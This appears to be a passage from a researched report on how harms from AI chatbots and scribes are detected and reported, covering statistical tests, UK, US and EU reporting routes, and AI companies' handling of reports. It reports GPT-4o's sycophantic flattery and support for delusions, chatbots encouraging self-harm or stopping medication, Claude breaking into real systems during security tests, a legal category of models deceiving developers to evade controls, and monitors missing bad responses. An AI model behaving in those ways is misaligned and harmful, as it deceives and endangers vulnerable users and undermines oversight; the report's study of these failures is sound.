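Under-reporting does not change the ratio if people report the same share of every kind of harm, even if that share is only one in ten. The ratio also stays the same if one chatbot's users report everything twice as often as other people do. It changes when the share reported differs by kind of harm as well as by product. For example, psychiatrists may see many users of one chatbot and report their delusions, while another chatbot is popular with teenagers who tell nobody.

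Because of these weaknesses, Ohta and colleagues don't treat disproportionality alone as an assessment of causality. It is a low-effort way to decide what to investigate first.

### When do reports justify an alarm?

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting systems that each cover one AI product. People affected by the product describe their experiences. The organiser combines the reports as they arrive and acts if certain patterns appear. The organiser could be the company behind the product, an institution that uses it, or an outsider such as a government agency. A hospital might learn from its doctors' reports that an AI scribe tends to make mistakes with drugs that patients must take on a schedule, and then warn its staff and the supplier.

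The important step is to combine the reports. The staff of the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for events that are reported abnormally often after a particular vaccine. By contrast, according to Dai and colleagues, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, but they know of no further enforcement that came from patterns in the complaints.

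They think Twitter served this purpose by accident in April 2025, when likes and reposts showed OpenAI that many people had the same complaint about GPT-4o. Accounts of "spiritual delusions" on Reddit, some of which had been building for weeks, led to no comparable response. But the difference may have little to do with the websites, since OpenAI could fix the first problem by restoring the old model.

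An organiser who checks the data after every report will eventually see an alarming pattern by chance. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) offers a test that accounts for this repeated checking and identifies groups that are over-represented in the reports. The organiser needs to know each group's share of all users and chooses a factor, β. Over-representation counts as a problem when a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of users.

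One version of the test works like a series of bets. Suppose that night-time users are 10% of all users and β is 2, so the organiser wants to know whether they send in more than 20% of the reports. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that they do. With a moderate stake, his money grows by 40% whenever a report comes from a night-time user and shrinks by 10% whenever it doesn't. If the true share is exactly 20%, he breaks even on average, since 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If it is half, his money grows by about 26% with every two reports. (In the real test, the stake adapts to earlier results.)

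The organiser raises an alarm when the gambler has won enough to reach a threshold, which is the number of groups divided by the acceptable probability of a false alarm. With 29 groups and a probability of 10%, the threshold is £290, which the gambler in the example would pass after about 50 reports. The chance of even one false alarm across all 29 groups is then at most 10%, however often the organiser checks the results.

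Dai and colleagues tried this test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β at 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The researchers ran it in retrospect, already knowing to look for myocarditis. In 2021 a doctor would first have had to notice the condition, so the test doesn't replace alert professionals.

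A group may be over-represented in the reports only because its members report harm more readily. If the organiser can put an upper limit on this tendency, the test still gives a minimum for the real difference in risk. Suppose a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and its members report at most 1.25 times as readily as average for the same amount of harm. Their risk is then at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The 1.25 is hard to justify, and it has to come from evidence other than the reports.

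For psychosis, the test would also miss a chatbot that harmed all groups of users equally, because it only compares the groups with each other. It could also flag a harmless chatbot, because young men develop psychosis more often than most people and would be over-represented among the cases anyway. An organiser could partly correct for this over-representation by replacing each group's share of users with its expected share of new psychosis cases.

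### Separating danger from popularity

Two proposals from 2026, which share some researchers, try to get more out of public information. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that the number of reported incidents depends on how readily people report, how many people use the system, and how often each use does harm. They estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare the trends. They call a situation "escalating" if both exposure and harm per use are rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but each use is becoming safer. If the data are too poor, they leave it unclassified.

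Mengesha and colleagues' main example is conversations in which American users seek help from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that there were 4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. Harmful responses therefore rose by two-thirds, while their share of the conversations fell from 60% to 33%. They classify this change as "mitigating", but gave that classification a probability of only 59% when they allowed for uncertainty in the estimates.

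Even that may be too confident, because the improvement comes almost entirely from OpenAI's published test results for its own successive models, which were applied to every company's chatbots. Those results also count bad responses rather than people harmed.

Still, their figures are much more informative than the raw counts. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. They estimated that these entries described two instances of harm in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025. Most of the increase came from two entries that each summarised many cases, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

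*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the phases of an epidemic to harms from AI. A type of harm might go from no known cases to rare ones, then grow rapidly and level off, until precautions reduce it. Each phase calls for a different response, such as closer monitoring while cases are rare and mandatory reporting once they spread.

They tested the idea on self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. They worked out the phase for each month twice, once from incidents in the news and once from the official reports. The two results agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Automated reading of press coverage was therefore almost useless even for crashes on public roads, and it is unlikely to do better for private conversations.

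Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the data as one input. In their own attempt, they assumed that companies rarely make a product more dangerous, so changes in the number of crashes mostly reflect how far the cars drive. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a clear counterexample for chatbots, though the assumption may be reasonable for cars. A panel on chatbots would need to know about model changes as well as user numbers.

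### Studies that could settle the cause

All these methods start from people who came to harm or complained. To establish a cause, researchers also need comparable information about people who didn't.

Sentinel sites could supply a comparison group fairly soon. For example, ten clinics could ask every patient with a first psychotic episode about chatbot use, and ask the same questions of patients of the same age and sex who came for other reasons. If 40 of 200 patients with psychosis were heavy users, compared with 20 of 200 in the other group, the odds of heavy use would be 2.25 times as high among the patients with psychosis. The Vanderbilt study also had comparison groups, but it relied on what clinicians had happened to write down.

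The questions should cover a period before the first symptoms, such as three to six months before anyone noticed a change. Otherwise the study would count people who turned to a chatbot because they were already ill. Dated chat logs would help, because a patient who blames the chatbot may remember using it more than he did. The choice of comparison patients also matters. If depressed people use chatbots heavily too, comparing against them could hide a real effect.

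A cohort study avoids relying on people's memories by recording chatbot use first and waiting to see who falls ill. It would have to be very large, since only about 25 in 100,000 people in the general population would develop a psychotic disorder in a year. Researchers could instead follow people whom clinics already consider at high risk. If one in ten of them became psychotic within a year, a study of 1,000 people would include 100 cases. But the result might not apply to people with no earlier signs of illness. For more common harms, such as lost sleep or dependency, a cohort of a few thousand people from the general population would be enough.

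Researchers could also link usage records to medical records, with users' consent. A million linked users would have about 250 new cases a year, and the records would give accurate dates for both the conversations and the diagnoses. Researchers could then compare each patient's weeks of heavy use with the same patient's other weeks. This would rule out differences between people, such as family history, as an explanation, but early symptoms could still have led to the heavy use.

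Changes to a model offer a way around that problem. When a company replaces a model for everyone on the same day, the date has nothing to do with who is becoming ill. Early illness would be hard pressed to explain a sudden rise in new cases just afterwards, although publicity about the change could still make doctors record more of them. The sycophantic GPT-4o update lasted only about a week, which is too short to detect such a rise. In a region with a million users, about five new psychotic disorders would be expected in a week, so even a 20% increase would add only one case.

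Longer-lasting changes in model behavior are more promising for testing whether a pattern is real. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations and the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. If that difference affects patients, the rate of new cases among heavy users should have fallen as people moved to the newer models, even while the number of users grew.

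A gradual release would be better still, if the company chose at random who got the safer model first. Suppose each group had 10 million users. Over three months, about 625 people in each would normally develop a new psychotic disorder. If the older model raised the risk by 20%, its group would have about 125 more cases, too many to attribute to chance. No one would have to be given a model worse than the one already on sale. But the company would have to cooperate, and researchers would need medical records for both groups.

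Workplace tools are much easier to study. Social workers made mistakes in their notes long before AI scribes, so a council needs to know how often they made them. It could introduce the scribe in a few randomly chosen teams at a time, record a sample of meetings in every team, with permission, and have someone compare the notes with the recordings. A few hundred meetings might be enough to show whether notes made with the scribe contain more invented details than notes social workers write themselves.

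## Where can a professional send a report today?

Whether a report about an AI product reaches anybody with power over the company depends largely on the product's legal category. A GP who suspects that a pill has harmed a patient doesn't have this problem, because every licensed medicine falls under the same reporting scheme. Regulators in the UK and the US take reports from anyone about AI that counts as a medical device. General-purpose chatbots usually don't count, so a report about one tends to reach volunteers, or a body that deals mainly with something else, such as misleading advertising. The European Union, California and New York have laws on AI incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues knew of no others in May 2026. Those laws put the duty to report mainly on companies.

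### Yellow Card and the maker's claims

Anyone in the UK can file a Yellow Card, including a teacher, a social worker or a patient's relative. Staff at the MHRA read the reports, and the agency can make a manufacturer investigate, warn users or take a product off the market. The MHRA accepts reports about software, apps and AI, but only as medical devices.

Whether software is a medical device depends much more on its *intended purpose*, the use its maker claims for it, than on how people use it. Under UK regulations, the claims that count are those on the label, in the instructions and in the advertising. A product is a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating a disease or injury.

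If an app that its maker advertises as a treatment for depression tells a client to stop taking her tablets, her psychologist can report it through the Yellow Card scheme. If a general-purpose chatbot gives another client the same advice, the case falls outside the scheme unless the company has claimed a medical purpose for the chatbot. Many people use chatbots for health information anyway. *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), a background paper for a UK consultation on the rules, cites a survey in which chatbots were the main source of health information for just under one in ten people.

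Medical device manufacturers have had stricter duties in Great Britain since 16 June 2025. They must investigate serious incidents and report them to the MHRA, along with any significant rise in incidents too minor to report individually. The regulations define a serious incident as one that led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health.

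The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies* (2025) gives therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions as one example of what can go wrong. So British device law already covers the kind of harm that psychiatrists have described in ChatGPT users, but only if the chatbot is sold as therapy.

### AI scribes after July 2026

NHS England's guidance of April 2025 said that using generative AI to summarise would probably make an AI scribe a medical device. The MHRA settled the question on 29 July 2026, when it stated in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) that summarising does not make a scribe a medical device.

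An AI scribe is not a medical device if its maker sells it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to check. Nor is software that drafts a discharge letter, fills in a medication list or suggests the clinical code for a condition that someone named aloud. A scribe becomes a medical device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or to order tests without a clinician's approval.

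Two of the nine worked examples in the guidance describe scribes that do the same thing. One maker claims only that its scribe summarises the conversation, while the other claims that its scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", so only the second counts as a medical device. If both scribes left a penicillin allergy out of a summary, the two patients would be in the same danger, but a doctor could report only the second scribe through the Yellow Card scheme.

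The MHRA accepts that generative AI sometimes goes beyond its stated purpose, but says that unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". An AI scribe that invents suicidal thoughts in a patient's record can therefore stay outside the medical device rules, however serious the error. This is somewhat logical, because otherwise one bad sentence could turn any note-taking program into a medical device. But it also leaves invented and missing details, the obvious dangers of a scribe, mostly outside Yellow Card.

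A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't exempt a product from the rules if the maker's website or sales presentation implies a medical use. Makers also have to reassess whether a product is a medical device every time they change it, so an update could turn a scribe into a device without the doctor who uses it noticing. A doctor who isn't sure whether a tool counts as a device could reasonably file a Yellow Card anyway, let the MHRA decide, and record the error in her hospital's own system.

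The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, can look at AI scribes whether or not they are medical devices. It has begun an investigation into their use in hospitals (HSSIB, *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations*, 2026). It can demand evidence but can only recommend changes.

### What the National Commission wants to change

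The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. A year later, after hearing from more than 12,000 people, the Commission published 44 recommendations. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the main ones. Regulators would monitor AI devices throughout their working life instead of relying on a single approval, and new models might start under close supervision.

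The public would also be able to look up the safety record of a particular AI device, including any adverse incidents. A doctor with one strange case could then check whether anyone else had seen the same thing. McBride had to write to *The Lancet* to find that out.

The Commission also wants a better Yellow Card scheme, a new definition of a medical device and fines for manufacturers that break the law, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It is concerned that manufacturers themselves place many AI products in Class I, the lowest risk class. For doctors, the new definition may matter less than knowing that Yellow Card already covers AI devices. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, a summary of the Commission's earlier findings, reports that many clinicians didn't know this.

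The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Most of the work is still to come. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) lists the first steps, which include draft guidance by December 2026 on how makers should handle changes to their devices and a 2027 consultation on which AI products count as devices. The MHRA will also test ways to monitor devices after sale in the third phase of its AI Airlock, a programme for trying out new rules with developers.

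The MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) says the changes should make it easier for health professionals to give feedback and file reports. A new definition might also cover some health chatbots. It would do little for a teacher or a housing lawyer, because the products they worry about usually have no medical purpose under any definition.

### MedWatch and the American gap

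The US counterpart of Yellow Card is MedWatch, the reporting programme of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Health professionals, patients and relatives can report voluntarily. Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but doctors' private offices don't have to. FDA staff review the reports, and the agency can demand information from the maker, warn the public or order a recall. It also publishes device reports in a searchable database, long known as MAUDE, so Americans already have much of what the British Commission is asking for.

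American law, like British law, defines a medical device by what its maker intends it to do, and Congress has excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), most mental health apps are therefore sold as wellness products that the agency has never reviewed, and users may not know the difference between those apps and medical devices. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none for mental health. Mengesha and colleagues note that, as of May 2026, the FDA still had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder.

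An American psychiatrist can report a faulty heart monitor to a system designed for that purpose, but she has no such system for the chatbot her patient talks to every night. She can still send in a form about ChatGPT, but OpenAI has none of a device maker's duties to report and investigate unless the FDA treats ChatGPT as a device.

The FDA wrote its paper for the Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI in mental health. The panel's topics included monitoring products after sale, and the paper lists several possible problems, such as a device leaving out important medical information or a patient's symptoms getting worse with use. But the meeting focused on products that diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions, not on the general-purpose chatbots that most of the patients in published case reports had used. The committee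 can only advise, and the FDA stated that the paper was neither draft nor final guidance.

### Are health chatbots already medical devices?

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses people's own medical records to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer doesn't settle whether the product is legally a medical device.

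Martin and Peile base their argument on how the FDA may establish what a maker intends. The agency can consider any relevant evidence, including the product's design, its advertising and what the maker knows about its customers. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms. Martin and Peile regard diagnosis as part of the design if the company doesn't stop ChatGPT Health from answering such questions with a diagnosis. One medical function would give the FDA authority, even if the product's other functions concerned only diet and exercise.

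They are probably right that the FDA can look past a disclaimer, but their inference that missing guardrails show an intention to diagnose is much less secure. Search engine owners also know that people type in their symptoms, yet few would call a search engine a medical device. ChatGPT Health is a better candidate for that label because it applies its answers to the user's own records. In Britain this argument would be harder to make because the regulations define intended purpose by the maker's claims, although the MHRA expects makers to consider what a reasonable user would think the product is for.

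*Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, a December 2025 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, takes the opposite view. It argues that wellness chatbots offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises, and that their makers don't claim to treat any disease. Classifying the chatbots as medical devices would cost each maker $11,423 a year in registration fees, on top of the much larger cost of evidence and paperwork. Users would then pay more or lose access, in a country that is short of therapists. The article cites a study in which a chatbot called Therabot reduced depressive symptoms by 51%, and another, by the developers of a chatbot called Ash, in which 72% of users reported feeling less lonely.

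The Therabot result fits poorly with the rest of the argument. If a chatbot halves the symptoms of depression, it is hard to argue that it isn't a treatment, and a company that advertised the result would be making a medical claim. But the worry about access is serious. An opinion piece in Newsday also urges the federal government to help patients get medical expertise from the general-purpose tools they already use, and many of the American psychologists surveyed in April 2026 had patients who felt supported by a chatbot.

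Both sides treat device status as a package of two requirements. A company must prove that its product is safe before sale, and it must report harms afterwards. Most of the drawbacks that *Reason* warns about come from the first requirement. A law could require reports of harm without requiring approval before sale, which would address much of the objection about access.

In April 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) wrote to the leaders of three congressional caucuses, calling for compulsory safety monitoring and adverse event reporting for mental health chatbots. It also asked Congress to clarify when AI tools count as medical devices, and to ban chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental illness without regulatory review.

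The AMA's announcement doesn't specify who would have to report, who would receive the reports, or whether a doctor could file one. The reporting system's usefulness would depend on those details. If only companies reported, a hospital admission would usually go unrecorded because the company wouldn't hear about it.

### What the AI incident laws require

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers *high-risk* AI systems, which include software for marking students' work, deciding school admissions or assessing claims for public benefits. The companies that provide these systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and organisations that use them, such as schools and councils, must pass on the incidents they find. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing *systemic risk*, and their makers must report to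 the EU's AI Office.

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Indirect harm matters a great deal for AI because a person usually acts on the output. In draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act from September 2025, the European Commission gave the example of an AI system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. A psychotic episode that needs hospital care could presumably also count as serious harm to health if a chatbot contributed to it. But if a doctor catches an AI system's tenfold dosing error in time, it isn't a serious incident under the Act, because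 the harm has to have happened. The British device rules also include incidents that might have led to harm. Mengesha and colleagues object that the Act's definition leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

The duty on makers of general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The Act set most of the high-risk rules to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as education and welfare. Article 73 will have very little effect until those rules apply.

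Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not require doctors or teachers to report anything. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority, but the complaint must be about a breach of the Act, not just a harm. A teacher who thinks that essay-marking software gives foreign pupils lower marks might have grounds for a complaint, but a psychiatrist with a deluded patient would need some reason to think that a company had broken a rule. For general-purpose models, the Act's voluntary code of practice suggests that companies tell users and other outsiders how to report serious incidents to them. A professional's report may then reach the AI Office only if the company passes it on.

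California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and is much narrower. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's internal parameters, and this results in death or injury
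- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

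Any member of the public may report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. A doctor or teacher there can therefore file a report in principle, but it is very hard to imagine one seeing an incident that qualifies. If a chatbot worsened the psychosis of a thousand patients in separate conversations, that would not be a single catastrophic incident. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in 2027, covers the same sort of event and also applies to only a handful of companies.

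These laws won't do much to put professionals in touch with each other either. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state requires incident reports to be made public. In the EU, reports go to several different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. A psychiatrist in Lyon and another in Turin could see the same kind of patient and never hear of each other, even if both companies filed correct reports on time.

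### Hospitals, schools and councils

The simplest way to report a problem with a tool that a hospital uses is often the hospital's own incident system. In England, staff can record incidents and near misses in a national NHS service called Learn from Patient Safety Events, usually through their local system. The service also takes reports about products that aren't medical devices, so it is the natural place to report an error by an AI scribe that only writes summaries. NHS staff look for patterns across the country and can issue safety alerts, but they have no direct power over the software company. American hospitals also have internal systems, and some share their reports through patient safety organisations.

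These systems are for things that go wrong in care. When a patient becomes ill after months of talking to a chatbot at home, the hospital has made no mistake, so a nurse may reasonably wonder whether the case belongs there. If she records it, it may be filed among falls and medication errors, with no category that would help anyone find it later.

Schools have a clear route for reporting danger to a child. A teacher in England who learns of a sexual deepfake of a pupil tells the school's designated safeguarding lead, who can bring in children's services or the police. The pupil can also ask for help removing the picture through Report Remove, a service from Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation. In an American school, the Title IX coordinator may take the case as sexual harassment. All these people have good reason to focus on the children, but unless the police investigate, normally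 no one is responsible for finding out which app made the picture or whether pupils at other schools have used it.

A teacher has even fewer places to report harms that put no child in immediate danger. If she notices that her pupils can no longer plan an essay, she can tell the head of department or complain to the supplier of the school's chatbot. No education regulator in England runs anything like Yellow Card for teaching software. A social worker who finds errors in case notes written by the council's AI scribe can tell her manager, and the council can use its contract to press the supplier, but no national service collects these errors.

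### Regulators of consumers, data and professions

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes complaints from anyone about almost any product. In March 2025, a woman complained to it about ChatGPT's advice to her son. The agency doesn't resolve individual complaints, but it looks for patterns in them, shares them with other law enforcement agencies, and can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Few other bodies both accept complaints from anyone and have real power over chatbot companies. But the FTC's lawyers mostly deal with what companies promised and how they treated customers, and its complaint form isn't designed to collect a psychiatric history.

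Data protection regulators can help when the harm is a false record. If a council's AI scribe wrongly records that a mother has had suicidal thoughts, she can ask the council to correct the note and then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, which can order a correction. The complaint has to come from her or from someone acting for her. A social worker who finds the same error in six families' files can alert the council's data protection officer, but she needs each family's permission to complain to the regulator for them.

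Professional regulators oversee professionals, not the products they use. A judge who finds invented cases in a filing can refer the lawyer to a regulator for possible discipline. The regulator can't order the company that made the AI tool to change anything, and a lawyer who wants to warn others about a research tool has no reason to report it to the regulator.

### Volunteer databases

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what to include. It accepts incidents involving any kind of AI, which makes it much broader than the official channels. But its submission form is built around a link to a published account, so a therapist with an unpublished case has little to submit. Like press coverage, the database is skewed towards dramatic cases, and Mengesha and colleagues add that such collections favour events reported in English.

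The Human Line Project takes accounts directly from people whom chatbots have harmed and from their families, and it runs support groups. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, started it in 2025 after someone close to him had a breakdown during heavy chatbot use. It is probably the most natural place for a relative to report what happened. A professional can suggest it to a family, but confidentiality restricts what she can share about a patient's case herself. Neither project can demand a chat log or make a company respond, though a company can read what they publish and follow up through its own reporting channels.

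The five observations below are imaginary, but all resemble cases that professionals have described or could easily meet.

| Observation | Where it can go now | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital doctor in England corrects a tenfold dose error by a scribe sold only for summaries | The hospital's incident system and the national NHS service | The NHS can warn other hospitals, and the hospital can press the supplier; Yellow Card doesn't cover the product |
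| An American therapist's client stops taking lithium after ChatGPT encourages the idea | The FTC, or a MedWatch form that may lead nowhere | The FTC could use it in a case about unfair practices, but no agency has a clear duty to investigate the medical harm |
| A teacher in England hears of a sexual deepfake of a pupil | The safeguarding lead, children's services and the police | They can protect the girl and deal with whoever made the image; nobody routinely collects reports about the app |
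| A social worker finds that a scribe has invented suicidal thoughts in a mother's file | The council; the Information Commissioner's Office if the mother complains | The council can correct the file, but no national body compares it with errors in other councils |
| A solicitor's new client has accepted a bad divorce settlement because a chatbot called it generous | No public body that collects such cases | The solicitor can try to reopen the settlement, and other solicitors will probably never hear of it |

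## What can an AI company do with a report?

An AI company can act on a report in ways a doctor can't, because it has the conversations, knows which version of the model wrote each reply, and can change the product within hours. It usually doesn't know what happened to someone after the conversation ended, but a professional may be able to tell it.

### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. Some users fall into more than one group. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first two figures at about 560,000 and 1.2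 million people, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to how each kind of distress appears in a conversation, asked outside clinicians to review them, and looked for matching conversations in real traffic. Like a loose case definition, a small error rate can greatly inflate the count of something this rare. Suppose that 400 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system finds 300 of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,500 of the other users. It would flag about 700 people per million, or 0.07%, and more than half would be false alarms. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter system would miss more people in trouble, but its announcement doesn't give the rate of false alarms or of missed cases.

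Even a perfect count of these signs would not measure harm. OpenAI's figure for one week is almost three times the 200,000 new cases of psychotic disorder expected among 800 million people in a year. Most of the people counted were probably ill already, manic, mildly deluded or wrongly flagged. The estimate can't show whether ChatGPT made any of them worse. It also leaves out anyone who stayed up all night talking to the chatbot but wrote nothing strange.

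OpenAI's measurements of its own improvement vary with the method. After an update to GPT-5, automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations rated 92% of replies acceptable, up from 27% for the previous version, so unacceptable replies fell by almost 90%. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated a fall of 65%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies. The three comparisons use different conversations and different older models, so their results needn't agree, but the automated tests alone would greatly overstate the improvement.

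OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a new total of 900 million weekly users but no new estimates of distress. If the old percentages still applied to the 1.2 billion weekly users of November 2026, 840,000 people would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million would show signs of suicidal planning. Those percentages may well no longer apply, since OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

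### Advisers and reporters

OpenAI's Global Physician Network has nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with the 2025 work by writing ideal replies, rating replies from different models or advising on the general approach. They agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so a therapist who reports a harmful reply may find that other experts see nothing wrong with it. OpenAI also worked with its Council on Well-Being and AI on a planned feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support.

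Advisers mostly answer the questions that a company puts to them. A psychologist who rates replies about suicide may never have occasion to mention that three of her own patients have stopped sleeping. The company also chooses its advisers, but the first sign of a new harm could appear in any clinic, school or law office. A reporting channel therefore has to accept unsolicited cases from people the company doesn't know. OpenAI's two accounts of its mental health work, from October 2025 and February 2026, don't mention such a channel for professionals.

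ChatGPT's feedback buttons are a poor substitute for a therapist's report. The therapist isn't in the conversation, so she can't press thumbs-down, and a man who believes that ChatGPT has recognised him as a prophet is more likely to press thumbs-up. OpenAI has also expanded access to crisis hotlines in ChatGPT. That may save lives, but OpenAI can't learn what happened next just by giving a user a hotline number.

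### The GPT-4o withdrawal

OpenAI reacted within days to outside complaints about the sycophantic update to GPT-4o that it released in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on Friday 25 April, and staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

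VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports from outside OpenAI that ChatGPT flattered people excessively and even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

User feedback had probably also helped to cause the fault. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In the trial before release, OpenAI had also relied on whether users liked the model, and their approval was misleading. User feedback did help to correct the fault after release, once staff knew what was wrong.

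OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was people's impressions, and to announce model updates along with their known limitations. The last promise matters to professionals. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance, so a therapist who noticed a change in a client that weekend had no easy way to know that the chatbot had changed too. Willison, who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the fuller one to a good post-mortem of a computer outage.

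But this case was unusually easy. The flattery was obvious within a few messages, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts weekly users at 500 million, and the company had an older model ready to restore. A therapist reporting on one client whose delusions grew over three months has none of these advantages.

### What has to happen inside the company

Take the therapist whose client stopped taking lithium after ChatGPT encouraged the idea, and suppose that she sends OpenAI a careful report.

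Someone at the company has to read the report and understand that stopping lithium can be dangerous. If it arrives among complaints about passwords and payments, it may go unread for weeks. The people who handle disturbing material may also be too busy to read it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review.

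Staff then have to match the report to a conversation. The therapist probably doesn't know which account her client used, and she would need the client's consent to share the log. Without the account or the log, the company knows only that someone discussed lithium with ChatGPT that spring, as many people will have done. The client may also have deleted the conversation.

**Reproduction.** Next, staff try to get the model to give the same advice again. A chatbot's replies vary, so a few failed attempts prove little. If the model encourages people to stop taking lithium one time in fifty, twenty attempts will miss the problem about two-thirds of the time. The reply may also have depended on hours of earlier conversation or on a version that the company has since replaced. A chatbot's memory can also affect its replies, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

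One bad reply could be a fluke, so the company has to search for similar conversations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss cases. Anthropic was looking for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, but it had missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other cases as serious.

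Those transcripts came mostly from Anthropic's own testing and training, and a web address is easy to search for. Encouragement to stop a medicine might be one warm sentence that doesn't name the drug, which would be harder to find. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated monitor on 100 invented therapy conversations written by clinicians. The monitor detected every user who showed signs of self-harm, but missed about a quarter of the conversations in which the AI therapist responded badly to those signs. The lithium report would require a search for bad responses by the AI, the harder of the two tasks. None of the monitor's eight categories specifically covered delusions or advice about medication.

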